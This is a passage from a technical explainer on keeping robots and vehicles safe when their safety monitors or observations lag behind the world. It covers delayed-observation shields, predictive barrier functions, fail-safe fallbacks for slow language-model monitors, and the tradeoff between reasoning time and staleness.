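Factories use a simpler version. The standard ISO 13855 specifies how far from a dangerous machine to place a safeguard such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when someone breaks its beam. The basic formula is

$$S = K \times T + C,$$

where $K$ is the speed at which a person or a hand approaches, $T$ is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and $C$ is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them. The product $K \times T$ is the rate-times-age bound, with the stopping time included in $T$. There are no squared terms because the machine stays where it is. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a machine that stops in half a second needs 0.8 metres plus the allowance.

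The current version is the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the 2010 one. The new calculation is more structured and more complex, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment. The standard does not consider people who approach by running, jumping or falling, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British publisher's description of the same edition. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 2 metres in the half-second that the machine needs to stop. So even this well-established bound depends on an assumption about how people behave near machines.

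### Shields that allow for delay

The formulas above suit movement along a line. When several things move and each has a choice of actions, a computer can search all the possibilities in advance. A *shield* is a safety filter computed this way from a finite model of the system. It replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Ordinary shields need to know the current state, but *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build shields that stay safe when observations arrive late.

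The method starts with a *safety game*, in which the fast policy and its environment take turns moving through a finite graph of states, some of which the designers have marked as unsafe. The game treats the environment as an opponent trying to force an unsafe state. Solving the game gives, for each state, all the actions after which the policy can still avoid unsafe states forever. When there is no delay, the shield looks up the current state and permits exactly those actions.

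With a delay of $\delta$ steps, the latest state the shield has received is $\delta$ steps old, but the shield also stores a queue of the $\delta$ actions committed since then. From the old state and the queue, it can compute the *forward set*, which contains every state the system could now be in, given those actions and any moves by the environment. An action is permitted only if it is safe from every state in the forward set and leaves at least one permitted action for the next step, when the current state will again be uncertain.

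*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives an example on a 7 by 9 grid, where a robot must never enter squares (4,4) and (6,7). At each step, the robot moves one square or stays put, and then its surroundings may push it one square in any direction. Suppose observations arrive one step late, the last one showed the robot at (3,4), and the robot has already committed to moving up. It is now at (3,5) or, if pushed, at (3,6), (3,4), (2,5) or (4,5). From (3,4), moving right would take it into the forbidden square (4,4), and staying put would allow a push into it. From (4,5), moving down would also take it into (4,4). Only "up" and "left" are safe from all five squares. If the shield had received the robot's current position and it was (3,6), it could have permitted every action.

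When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the shield has to choose a replacement. One way is to compare the *controllability* of the states that could follow, which is the longest delay under which the shield can still guarantee safety from each state. The shield takes the action that leads to the highest average controllability across those states. On the example grid, every safe square tolerates a delay of two steps, but four squares near the forbidden ones do not tolerate three, and the shield chooses "left". Another method, which needs less computation, counts the moves to the nearest unsafe state instead. Cano Córdoba proves that the two measures can differ by any amount in specially built games, although they mostly led to the same replacement in the tests.

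The thesis also shows that a shield remembering only the last $\mu$ of the $\delta$ committed actions in its queue can guarantee safety only from states at least $\delta - \mu + 1$ moves away from those where safety is already lost. With a delay of three steps, a shield that remembers none of its committed actions has to stay at least four moves away from those states, while one that remembers all three may be able to work one move away.

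Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with a driving program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, another car approaches the same junction and may brake or accelerate at any time. In the other, pedestrians at a crossing may move a metre in any direction every half-second. The tests used delays of up to 1.5 seconds, in half-second steps. The shields braked earlier when the delay was longer. They prevented every collision between cars and every breach of the pedestrian rule, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. With long delays, the shield often switched on and off several times during one approach, because it braked for worst cases that did not happen.

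A second test measured how much this caution reduced performance. A robot on a larger grid collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent any contact. The treasure and intervention figures below are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps, using the shield that counts moves to the nearest unsafe state.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected on the grid | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
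| Interventions by the shield on the grid | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Time to compute the car shield | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Time to compute the pedestrian shield | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

With a three-step delay, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures, and more than half of that loss came with the first step. The shield kept the robot further from where it had last observed the child, so the robot missed treasures that it could often have reached safely. A constraint that is too tight affects the delivery robot in the same way, by making it wait for a corridor that is already clear.

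Once there is any delay, each added step multiplies the computing time by about three and a half. If that continued, a car shield for a 4-second delay, or eight steps, would take about a day to compute. Designers could accept this for a fixed rule, because the computation happens before the car drives. But when a slow monitor marks a new region as unsafe, it changes the game itself, and the shield for the new game would not be ready for some time. Even at a delay of one second, the car shield took 48 seconds to compute. These shields are therefore poorly suited to rules that change during operation, though they can keep up with changing facts.

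The guarantee also depends on the model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues overstated how fast the cars could accelerate and understated how well they could brake, which made the shields more cautious but protected them against small errors. In the pedestrian test, rounding positions to a grid still occasionally left the shield with no permitted action. According to the thesis, the shield's behaviour is undefined when something happens that the model treats as impossible.

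### Predicting across a known delay

A control barrier function can handle a delay without searching a whole game. Suppose a command takes effect $\tau$ seconds after the filter sends it. The commands from the last $\tau$ seconds are already on their way, like the actions in the shield's queue, and the filter can't change them. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, store these commands and use them to simulate the machine forward to the moment when the next command will act. The filter then applies the usual condition to the predicted state $x_p$ instead of the present one:

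$$\dot{h}(x_p, u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x_p).$$

Ignoring even a short delay can void the guarantee. In one simulation, a Segway robot with an ordinary filter left its permitted zone when the delay was 30 milliseconds.

If the model of the machine is accurate, the machine's own motion needs no extra margin, however long the delay. The surroundings do, because their future commands are unknown. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, calculate this margin for a car that follows another with a delay $\tau$ of 1 second. Their filter predicts that the front car will keep its speed. If that car cannot accelerate or brake by more than $\bar{a}$, the predicted speed can be wrong by at most $\bar{a}\tau$ and the predicted position by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{a}\tau^2$. With $\bar{a} = 2.5$ metres per second squared, these errors are 2.5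 metres per second and 1.25 metres, and the filter subtracts both from its safety margin. In simulation, a filter that ignored the delay broke the distance limit even when the front car kept a constant speed. A filter that used prediction without the extra margin broke the limit when the front car braked. A filter with both kept the car within the limit.

Their calculation improves on the simple bound by using the front car's speed as well as its position. With only the car's position and a maximum speed of 20 metres per second, the filter would have to allow for an error of 20 metres after 1 second instead of 1.25. The relative advantage shrinks as the constraint ages, because the error in their calculation grows with the square of the time, while the simple bound grows in proportion to time. After 4 seconds, the two errors are 20 and 80 metres. Knowing a pedestrian's speed helps much less,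 since a pedestrian can stop or turn round within a step or two.

The prediction also needs the right delay. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car whose filter assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds when the true delay was 1.2. The car broke its distance limit, and stayed within it only with a further margin that grew as the car approached the limit. Reasoning models make this problem worse because their latency varies from one answer to the next. If the monitor sends the image's time stamp with its judgement, the enforcer can compute the image's age at every step instead of guessing it, and widen the margin as that age increases.

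### Facts that have no speed limit

All these methods need an upper limit on how fast something can change. Physics provides one for people and vehicles. A pedestrian may decide to cross the road at any moment but can only move so fast, so a car can allow for the decision without predicting it.

A price has no such limit and can jump from \$100 to \$120 between one trade and the next. A trader can still set a margin from past movements. If a price wanders at random, its typical movement over an age of $A$ seconds is $\sigma\sqrt{A}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical movement in one second. With $\sigma = \$0.10$, the price typically moves \$0.20 in 4 seconds, and a margin of three times that, \$0.60, would cover nearly all ordinary drift but not the jump to \$120. Such a margin makes a violation unlikely as long as the market behaves as it did in the past, which is a weaker guarantee than a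 light curtain provides.

Permissions and many rules are all-or-nothing. A patient either wants the robot in the room or doesn't, so no margin can account for a change of mind, and the robot can't bound the patient's intention from how quickly it changed before. Designers instead have to keep the robot's information more current. The hospital can send out a revised rule when it takes effect rather than at the next scheduled update. A permission can expire after a set time, much as some robot plans carry a deadline. The robot can also ask again at the door, which would avoid the error software agents make when they act on outdated consent. The patient may still change their mind while the robot is entering, so it also needs to be able to stop and back out.

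## What should the fast policy do while the monitor is thinking?

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a corridor where two people are standing beside a trolley, and queries its slow monitor about whether to go through. The answer takes 2 seconds. If the robot continues at full speed, it will travel 3 metres in that time and may end up between the two people. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second, it will go half as far. If it brakes, it will stop after about a metre and stand in the corridor, whatever the answer is. It can also keep moving while making sure it can still reach somewhere safe, such as a side bay ahead.

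### Carrying on or stopping

It makes most sense for the fast policy to carry on when the slow model's advice is useful but not essential. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a fast planner generates candidate paths for a robot in city streets, and a vision-language model takes 1 to 2 seconds to pick one. The robot keeps driving in the meantime and combines the model's latest choice with the planner's current scores. In scenes that were hard to interpret, the model's choices reduced the average distance from the reference path by 30%. On a real robot, the combined system needed substantially fewer human interventions than the planner alone.

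The model can only choose among the planner's paths, though, so it can't help when all of them are bad. The simulator also delayed the model's answers without reproducing how a real scene changes during the delay, so the simulated results provide little evidence about how the robot copes with outdated advice.

How to stop depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can brake, but a drone has to hover or land, and a robot arm may be holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains an arm to keep hold of the object if its task is prohibited, whatever stage it has reached. For example, the object may be a bottle that the arm must not put down. *SafeLoop* (2026) instead returns the arm to an earlier position stored as safe. That stored position can also go out of date, for example if someone has since put a hand there.

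### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready

Research on self-driving cars offers a rule for how long the fast policy should carry on. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff) describes a planner that always has an emergency manoeuvre ready to stop the car without a collision. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) develops this into a check that runs on a real car and keeps it safe indefinitely, provided that other road users obey the law.

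An ordinary planner first proposes an intended motion, based on what other road users will most likely do. The check then computes every position they could legally reach, and finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment on the intended motion at which the car could still avoid all of those positions. Starting at that moment, the check plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place. If it finds one, the car adopts a new plan to follow the intended motion until the time-to-react and then perform the emergency manoeuvre. Otherwise the car keeps its previous plan, including that plan's emergency manoeuvre.

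The safety argument works like the one for a Simplex switch. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each planning cycle, either a new plan passes the check or the car continues with the old one, which ends safely, so safety doesn't depend on where the intended motion came from.

Pek and Althoff tested this with a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. In one run, the car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy car. The check let it continue for 7 seconds, then braked and stopped it directly in front of the dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments. Checking a plan took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three experiments that the paper describes in detail.

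The researchers also recorded people driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich and calculated how often the check would have intervened. On the drive with the most interventions, it would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 cases (1.6%). About half of these interventions were justified, usually because the driver was too close to the car in front. Most of the others occurred because the software did not know the right-of-way rules. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

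A robot with a slow monitor can use the same rule and carry on without an answer until its time-to-react. But Pek and Althoff's check computes the emergency manoeuvre itself, within milliseconds. If a reasoning model has to choose the manoeuvre that suits the situation, that manoeuvre may no longer be possible by the time the model answers.

### Keeping several fallbacks reachable

AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues built in 2024, solves this problem when the monitor is a language model that answers within a limited time. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) distinguishes planners that add an emergency manoeuvre to a finished plan from planners that alter the plan so that a fallback stays possible. AESOP alters the plan so that several fallbacks stay possible at once.

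Its fast detector determines when to call the language model. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The fast detector compares this embedding with stored ones from normal operation and raises an alarm if even the closest matches are too different. The threshold is set so that about 95% of normal scenes would pass.

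A detector using a model with only 110 million parameters correctly classified 93% of written scene descriptions in an air taxi test, compared with 86% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. The detector is less reliable in unfamiliar places. In a driving simulation, a version that compared images directly raised false alarms on 5% of normal scenes when its memory included the same routes, and on 57% when it did not.

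After an alarm, the language model judges whether the scene is harmless or which recovery region the drone should fly to, such as another landing pad. Meanwhile the planner has to keep every available region within reach. At each step $t$, it plans one trajectory to the goal, with actions $u^0$, and one to each recovery region $i$, with actions $u^i$, over the next $T$ steps. Two constraints tie these trajectories together:

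$$u^i_{t} = u^0_{t} \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad\qquad u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

The first makes the next action towards the goal also the first action of every recovery. The second makes all the recovery trajectories identical for the $K$ steps that the language model may need. The drone can therefore follow their shared part before its recovery region has been chosen. In practice it usually slows down, because flying fast towards one region would put another out of reach.

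If the planner can find a valid plan at the beginning, this method guarantees that the drone always obeys its physical limits and always has at least one recovery available. It also guarantees that if the language model chooses a recovery region after an alarm, the drone is in that region within $T+1$ steps of the alarm and stays there.

To prove this, the researchers show that each plan leaves a valid plan for the next step. Before an alarm, the planner can take the old recovery trajectory, drop the action the drone has just carried out, and add one at the end that keeps the drone inside the region. After an alarm, it shortens $K$ and $T$ by one at every step, so the rest of the old plan still works for every region that was available at the alarm. If the answer arrives within $K$ steps, the trajectories have not yet separated, so the drone can follow whichever one the model chose.

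The theorem assumes that the drone moves as its model predicts, that it can remain in each region once it gets there, and that the answer arrives within $K$ steps. It does not guarantee that the detector notices a danger or that the language model chooses well. The language model's choice may also be out of date by the time it arrives, because it is based on the scene at the time of the alarm. For example, another drone could land on the chosen pad while the language model is thinking, and the planner would still deliver the first drone to that pad, as the theorem guarantees.

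Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. A planner that looked for a recovery path only after the language model had answered reached the chosen region in 15% of flights. One that kept recovery paths ready but ignored the model's delay did so in 23%. In one example, this planner could reach a grassy field when it consulted the model, but the drone had flown too far to land there by the time the model chose the field. AESOP reached the chosen region in every flight, which follows from the theorem because the simulation assumed that every answer arrived in time. The other planners' low scores are more informative, because one of them kept recovery paths ready and still failed in most flights.

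The researchers tested the language models' judgement separately, on written descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might meet. They measured the times on a real drone's computer and network connection.

| Language model | Correct | Dangerous anomalies missed | Harmless anomalies judged dangerous | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 77% | 18% | 28% | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 79% | 35% | 6% | not reported |
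| GPT-4, step by step | 90% | 11% | 10% | 18.88 s |

The simulated flights allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, based on another group's tests of GPT-4 with chat-style prompts. GPT-4 reached 90% accuracy by reasoning step by step, which took more than twelve times as long. The real flights used GPT-3.5 with a limit of 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries. The drone diverted when another drone occupied its landing pad, and it slowed down and then carried on when it saw an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard. No answer was late in these few flights, but no experiment combined the 100% recovery rate with a reasoner that had shown 90% accuracy.

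A longer limit would have kept the guarantee but made the drone slower. The delivery robot example shows how large the slowdown can be. If the robot's only fallback is a side bay 3 metres ahead, which it must not pass before the monitor answers, it can average 1.5 metres per second with a 2-second monitor but only 0.16 with a 19-second one, which is little better than stopping.

Newer models have not removed the delay. In 2026, Ravichandran and colleagues compared several on one data-centre graphics card. The smallest took an average of 2.2 seconds to assess a scene, while Qwen3-VL 30B, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 26.6 seconds.

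### Preparing the fallbacks in advance

Much of the reasoning can happen before an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that prepares fallbacks while the robot is operating normally. A vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to mark possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, in a drone's camera image. A reasoning model takes 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model, to list general dangers in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system stores both results.

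When an alarm comes, FORTRESS needs to know which places are dangerous without consulting the slow models again. It computes a danger score for each place $x$ and each listed danger $\phi$:

$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - \text{distance}\big(\text{objects near } x,\; \phi\big).$$

The distance is between the embeddings of the two descriptions, and a positive score means the place is unsafe. The threshold $\Delta_\phi$ comes from past safe operation, and nearly all safe descriptions are further from $\phi$ than the threshold. For a walking robot in a room under construction, a person and a ladder each counted as safe, but "person on a ladder" was close enough to "worker injury" to count as a hazard.

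This check takes 0.011 seconds, and planning a path that avoids the unsafe places takes 1.28 seconds on average. In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP avoided collisions but sometimes took the drone to a roof where people were having a party. Another planner stayed 4 metres away from every recognised object, harmless or not, and often found no path at all.

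The quality of the check depends heavily on the embedding model. In the room under construction, the check recognised 82% of the hazards with one embedding model and 51% with another. A reasoning model, o4-mini, recognised all of them when queried directly but also flagged 30% of the safe scenes. In a separate timing test, it took 2.7 seconds per answer.

A prepared fallback can go stale like any other constraint. A roof that was empty when the vision-language model marked it may be occupied by the time of the alarm. FORTRESS reduces this risk by rechecking the objects around the landing place and replanning on the way. In one simulation, a drone was heading to land on the ground when a skydiver and a falling box made its route unsafe, so it switched to landing on a building.

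The system treats each hazard as a circle of fixed size and each fallback as a fixed place. It can't yet plan a fallback such as merging into moving traffic. It also still needs a safe interval after the alarm, because the delivery robot would travel almost 2 metres at full speed in the 1.28 seconds that planning takes.

### A deadline for the current plan

AESOP needs an upper limit on the language model's response time. A small model on a robot's own computer may take most of a minute to respond, or may never respond. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) therefore calculates how long the current plan will remain safe and makes the robot brake when that time runs out, whether or not the model has responded.

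The robot considers possible braking times $s$ at intervals of 0.2 seconds, up to 10 seconds ahead. For each one, it predicts its own path $\bar{x}_s(\tau)$ if it follows the current plan until $s$ and then brakes to a stop. The deadline is the latest braking time for which this path stays clear of walls and people:

$$T_{\text{safe}} = \max\big\{\, s : \; h^{\text{w}}(\bar{x}_s(\tau)) - \Delta_s(\tau) \geq \varphi \;\text{ and }\; h^{\text{p}}_\tau(\bar{x}_s(\tau)) - \Delta_s(\tau) \geq 0 \;\text{ while moving} \big\}.$$

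Here $h^{\text{w}}$ is the clearance to the nearest wall and $h^{\text{p}}_\tau$ is the clearance to the regions where people may be at time $\tau$. The term $\Delta_s(\tau)$ is the radius of a *deviation tube*, which accounts for the robot straying from its predicted path. The value $\varphi$ is normally zero, and is negative only if the robot starts too close to a wall, so that the robot can still move away. If no braking time passes the test, the robot brakes immediately.

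The region around each person is a disc centred on their predicted position, and it grows the further ahead the prediction reaches. Iqbal sizes the discs by measuring how wrong the predictions were in a set of simulated scenes. The largest error in each scene gives one score, and the discs are just large enough to cover a chosen share of the scores. Assuming the worst about every pedestrian would be too cautious, because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 16 metres after 10 seconds. The width of the deviation tube is set in the same way from simulated drives. If the discs fail to cover a fraction $\delta$ of scenes and the tube a fraction $\zeta$ of drives, a new case stays within both with a probability of at least $1 - \delta - \zeta$, or 90% if each fraction is 5%. This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case margin because it holds only if people and the robot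 behave as they did in the simulations used for calibration, but it leaves the robot room to move.

For example, let the delivery robot drive at 1.5 metres per second towards a person 12 metres away, who should keep walking towards it at 1 metre per second. Let the disc grow by 0.2 metres every second, the tube add 0.1 metres, and the bodies of the robot and the person take up another 0.5 metres. If the robot brakes after $s$ seconds, it needs 1.5 seconds and 1.125 metres to stop. The clearance when it comes to rest is then

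$$12 - 1.2\,(s + 1.5) - 1.5\,s - 1.125 - 0.6 = 8.475 - 2.7\,s.$$

This is positive up to $s = 3.1$, so the deadline on the 0.2-second grid is 3.0 seconds. The robot can continue its current plan for those 3 seconds. The calculation doesn't depend on the language model's response time, so the robot stops safely even if the model never responds.

An answer that arrives in time can replace the plan. In Iqbal's system, the language model determines which corridors are open, and a route planner updates the route. The robot then schedules the switch for a fixed interval after the answer and works out the range of positions it might be in by then. It checks the new route from the corners of this range, using the same discs and tube. As in fail-safe planning, the robot switches only if the new route passes the check, which must also finish in time. Otherwise the old deadline still applies.

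### How much reasoning could the robot afford?

Iqbal tested the deadlines in 81,000 simulated missions, using recorded answers from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The robot had to interpret either a sign that closed a corridor or a delivery request that implied the destination without stating it. The building had corridors 3 metres wide and two routes to a goal 25 metres away. Four pedestrians walked through it and never made way for the robot.

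The researcher varied the computer's speed and the number of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) that the model could use for thinking. A desktop produced 39 tokens per second. An Orin, a small computer for robots, produced 10, or 5.9 when it was also processing camera images. Each combination of task, computer speed and reasoning policy ran for 1,500 missions. A policy passed only if there was strong statistical evidence that it kept close calls below 3%, wrong decisions below 5% and late arrivals below 10%. For wrong decisions, this required an observed rate of about 3.5% or less.

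When the model answered without thinking, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of missions with signs and 37% of those with deliveries. Full reasoning cut these figures to 1% and 2%. The robot never hit a wall or a person while moving, and no policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions.

Iqbal also found that letting the robot carry on until the deadline saved time. Compared with stopping for the whole time the model was thinking, it reduced late arrivals in the sign missions by 64% on the desktop with a budget of 256 tokens.

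How much reasoning the robot had time for depended on the computer. Full reasoning passed on the desktop and on the idle Orin. On the Orin that was also processing images, full reasoning made too many missions late, and immediate answers still produced too many wrong decisions. Only the 256-token budget passed for signs on that busy Orin. For deliveries, three rules passed by setting the budget separately for each request, mostly at 640 tokens.

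Iqbal then ran the language model live on the Orin while it controlled a simulated robot in real time. Each row of the table covers 150 missions.

| Orin | Task and budget | Thinking time | Wrong decisions | Late arrivals | Missions in which someone walked into the stopped robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Signs, 256 tokens | 26.4 s | 9 | 0 | 59 |
| Idle | Deliveries, 640 tokens | 54.4 s | 4 | 1 | 37 |
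| Processing images | Signs, 256 tokens | 45.0 s | 9 | 3 | 53 |
| Processing images | Deliveries, 640 tokens | 92.5 s | 4 | 2 | 42 |

There were no close calls. The wrong-decision rate for signs was 6%, slightly above the target this budget had met in the earlier test, but 300 missions are too few to show a real difference. Iqbal also replayed the live missions offline with the same recorded answers. The live run, the replay or both recorded a failure in 32 missions, and the two agreed on all three kinds of failure in 24 of those.

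The replays were less accurate about people walking into the stopped robot. In the live missions, checks of new routes failed or finished too late more often than in the replays, so the robot rejected two to seven times as many routes and stopped more often. A designer who tested only offline would have underestimated how often the robot blocked someone's way.

### Is a stopped robot safe?

Pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the 63,000 missions in the main offline round and in 32% of the live ones. Iqbal counts these contacts separately from close calls, and the deadline calculation doesn't cover the time after the robot stops. In the example above, the robot stops with just under 1.4 metres between it and the approaching person. If neither moves aside, the person walks into the robot 1.4 seconds later, even though the robot met its deadline.

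Real people usually walk around a stationary robot, so these percentages don't predict what would happen in a hospital. The simulated pedestrians represent people who don't see the robot or can't avoid it, such as a patient with poor sight or a porter behind a tall trolley. Braking removes the danger of a moving robot, but these people can still walk into the stopped one.

On the road, the law partly settles who is responsible for avoiding such a collision. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines *legal safety* as never causing an accident when other road users follow the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff's check can therefore ignore cars behind in the same lane, because their drivers must keep a safe distance. If one of them hits the car after it stops, the car still counts as legally safe. People in a hospital corridor have no such rules, so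 a designer there has to consider the collision itself as well as who is to blame for it.

Including the time at rest in Iqbal's calculation would not be enough. If someone's path leads straight through the robot, every stopping point on the robot's route may fail the test, and it would then brake immediately and still be in the way. It needs somewhere to stop off its route. Pek and Althoff give "standstill in dedicated areas" as an example of a safe state, and AESOP's drone could land on another pad or hover in a holding zone. The delivery robot could similarly keep a side bay within reach while it waits for an answer. Where there is no bay, it could pull over to the wall before it stops. In a corridor 3 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres across would then leave 2.4 metres free, enough for someone to push a bed past.

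## When does longer reasoning make supervision worse?

A safe place to wait gives the slow monitor more time to reason. Longer reasoning usually improves its assessment of the snapshot, but the corridor also has more time to change before that assessment takes effect. Beyond a certain point, each additional second of reasoning adds more errors than it removes.

### The best thinking time

A simple formula shows where that point lies. Its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor misjudges 25% of snapshots if it answers immediately, and a fraction $0.25e^{-t/5}$ of them if it thinks for $t$ seconds. Suppose also that the decisive fact, such as whether the corridor is open, changes $\lambda$ times per second on average. As long as $\lambda t$ is small, it is roughly the chance that the fact has changed by the time the monitor answers. The total chance of a wrong constraint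 is then about

$$E(t) = 0.25\,e^{-t/5} + \lambda t.$$

Each further second of thought removes $0.05\,e^{-t/5}$ from the first term and adds $\lambda$ to the second. The best thinking time is the one at which these two amounts are equal:

$$t^* = 5 \ln\!\left(\frac{0.05}{\lambda}\right).$$

| Thinking time | Snapshots misjudged | Total error, $\lambda = 0.001$ | Total error, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
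| 0 s | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 s | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| 8 s | 5% | 6% | 13% |
| 20 s | 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the fact changes about every 17 minutes, as when builders occasionally close a corridor. The best thinking time is about 20 seconds, which gives a total error of 2.5%. The exact time matters little here, since the error is 3.1% at 30 seconds and 4.4% at 10 seconds. A designer can choose a careful model and err toward slightly too much time.

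With $\lambda = 0.01$, the fact changes about every 100 seconds, as in a busy corridor. The best reasoning time is about 8 seconds, which gives a total error of 13%, including 8 percentage points from changes that happen while the monitor is reasoning. A model that judged snapshots better but took just as long would not reduce those 8 points. A computer that did the same reasoning in half the time would lower the minimum total error from 13% to about 8%.

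With $\lambda = 0.05$ or more, no amount of thinking helps. Two seconds of thought would reduce misjudged snapshots from 25% to 17% but add a 10% chance that the fact had changed. The monitor does best by answering immediately, though it is then wrong a quarter of the time. A better design has a fast sensor check this fact and lets the monitor set the rule that uses it.

The formula uses the thinking time as a constraint's age, but the average age is 1.5 times the thinking time when the monitor works without a break. Replacing $\lambda$ with $1.5\lambda$ accounts for this and shortens the best thinking times from 8 and 20 seconds to about 6 and 17.5. Adding the two chances also counts some errors twice, but correcting for this changes the best times by less than half a second.

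A designer can estimate both parts of the formula from recordings. Running the monitor on recorded snapshots with different thinking times shows how quickly its misjudgements fall, and later images from the same recordings show how often the right answer changes. The designer should measure the time the model actually takes, because it may not follow the budget it is given. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found almost the same accuracy with budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But the budgets were only instructions in the prompt, and the length of the reasoning barely changed between them, so the result leaves open whether more thinking would have helped.

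The rate $\lambda$ depends on the task as well as the surroundings, because it counts only changes that alter the right answer. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) added controlled delays to robot policies that handle moving objects in simulation. An object moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 1 centimetre during a 100-millisecond delay. At that speed, the delay reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Old observations did the most harm in tasks that need precision, and a centimetre matters more when a robot places a bowl on a narrow plate than when it drops a package into a wide basket.

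### When the world doesn't wait

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested language models on Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue whether or not the player has chosen a move. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares food with a partner. Each game step lasts as long as the model takes to generate a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 in the slowest games to 4,000 in the fastest. If the player has no move ready, it continues in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

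A planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which may reason for several game steps before producing a series of moves. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 in the slowest games to 0.05 in the fastest. In one game of Snake, the snake had already moved on while the agent was still reasoning about its position at the first step, and the outdated plan drove the snake into a wall. A reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. It kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because it often took the nearest apple without predicting that this would lead into a trap.

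The researchers' own system, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. The planner reasons continuously, and towards the end of each step the reactive model reads the current game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the games became faster, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as they became harder. The planner's reasoning is useful even when it is based on an earlier game state, because some of its conclusions go out of date slowly. A warning that the nearest apple leads into a trap can still be correct after the snake has moved a square, while a list of exact moves may not be.

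Two simpler remedies did less well. Cutting off R1's reasoning at the end of each step gave a score of 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, a model that normally answers quickly. The researchers also had R1 write a program that chose moves from the current state, instead of a plan. This helped in Freeway, where a simple algorithm works, but did worse than ordinary plans in the other two games, whose strategies are harder to put into code.

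On DeepSeek's public service, a step of 8,000 tokens lasted about 6 minutes. AgileThinker still scored highest in all three games when the researchers measured time in seconds instead of tokens. Much faster models could play at a more natural speed, but they would have the same problem whenever the game changed faster than they could reason.

Like longer reasoning, a larger model can give better judgement but takes more time. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters at several levels of numerical precision. Lower precision makes a model faster and, beyond some point, less accurate. One test, HFTBench, simulates trading in two shares using one day's price data, and gives better prices to agents that respond sooner. The other is the fighting game Street Fighter.

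In a simulated day of trading, the largest model did best when slightly compressed. It answered in 713 milliseconds and gained 26.5%, compared with 1,302 milliseconds and 17.2% at full precision. Compressing it further cut the response time to 623 milliseconds but reduced the gain to 12.9%. A model half the size answered in 386 milliseconds but made bad trades and lost 7.3%. In Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters that answered in about 200 milliseconds did best, and a smaller model that took 142 milliseconds did worse. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in under 200 milliseconds brings no advantage.

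These results show that the best balance differs by task, but they don't locate it precisely. The simulated exchange's pricing rule sets the cost of each millisecond of delay, so the trading gains don't predict real profits. In Street Fighter, the best setting won 32 of 40 matches against a fixed opponent, only three more than a slower setting.

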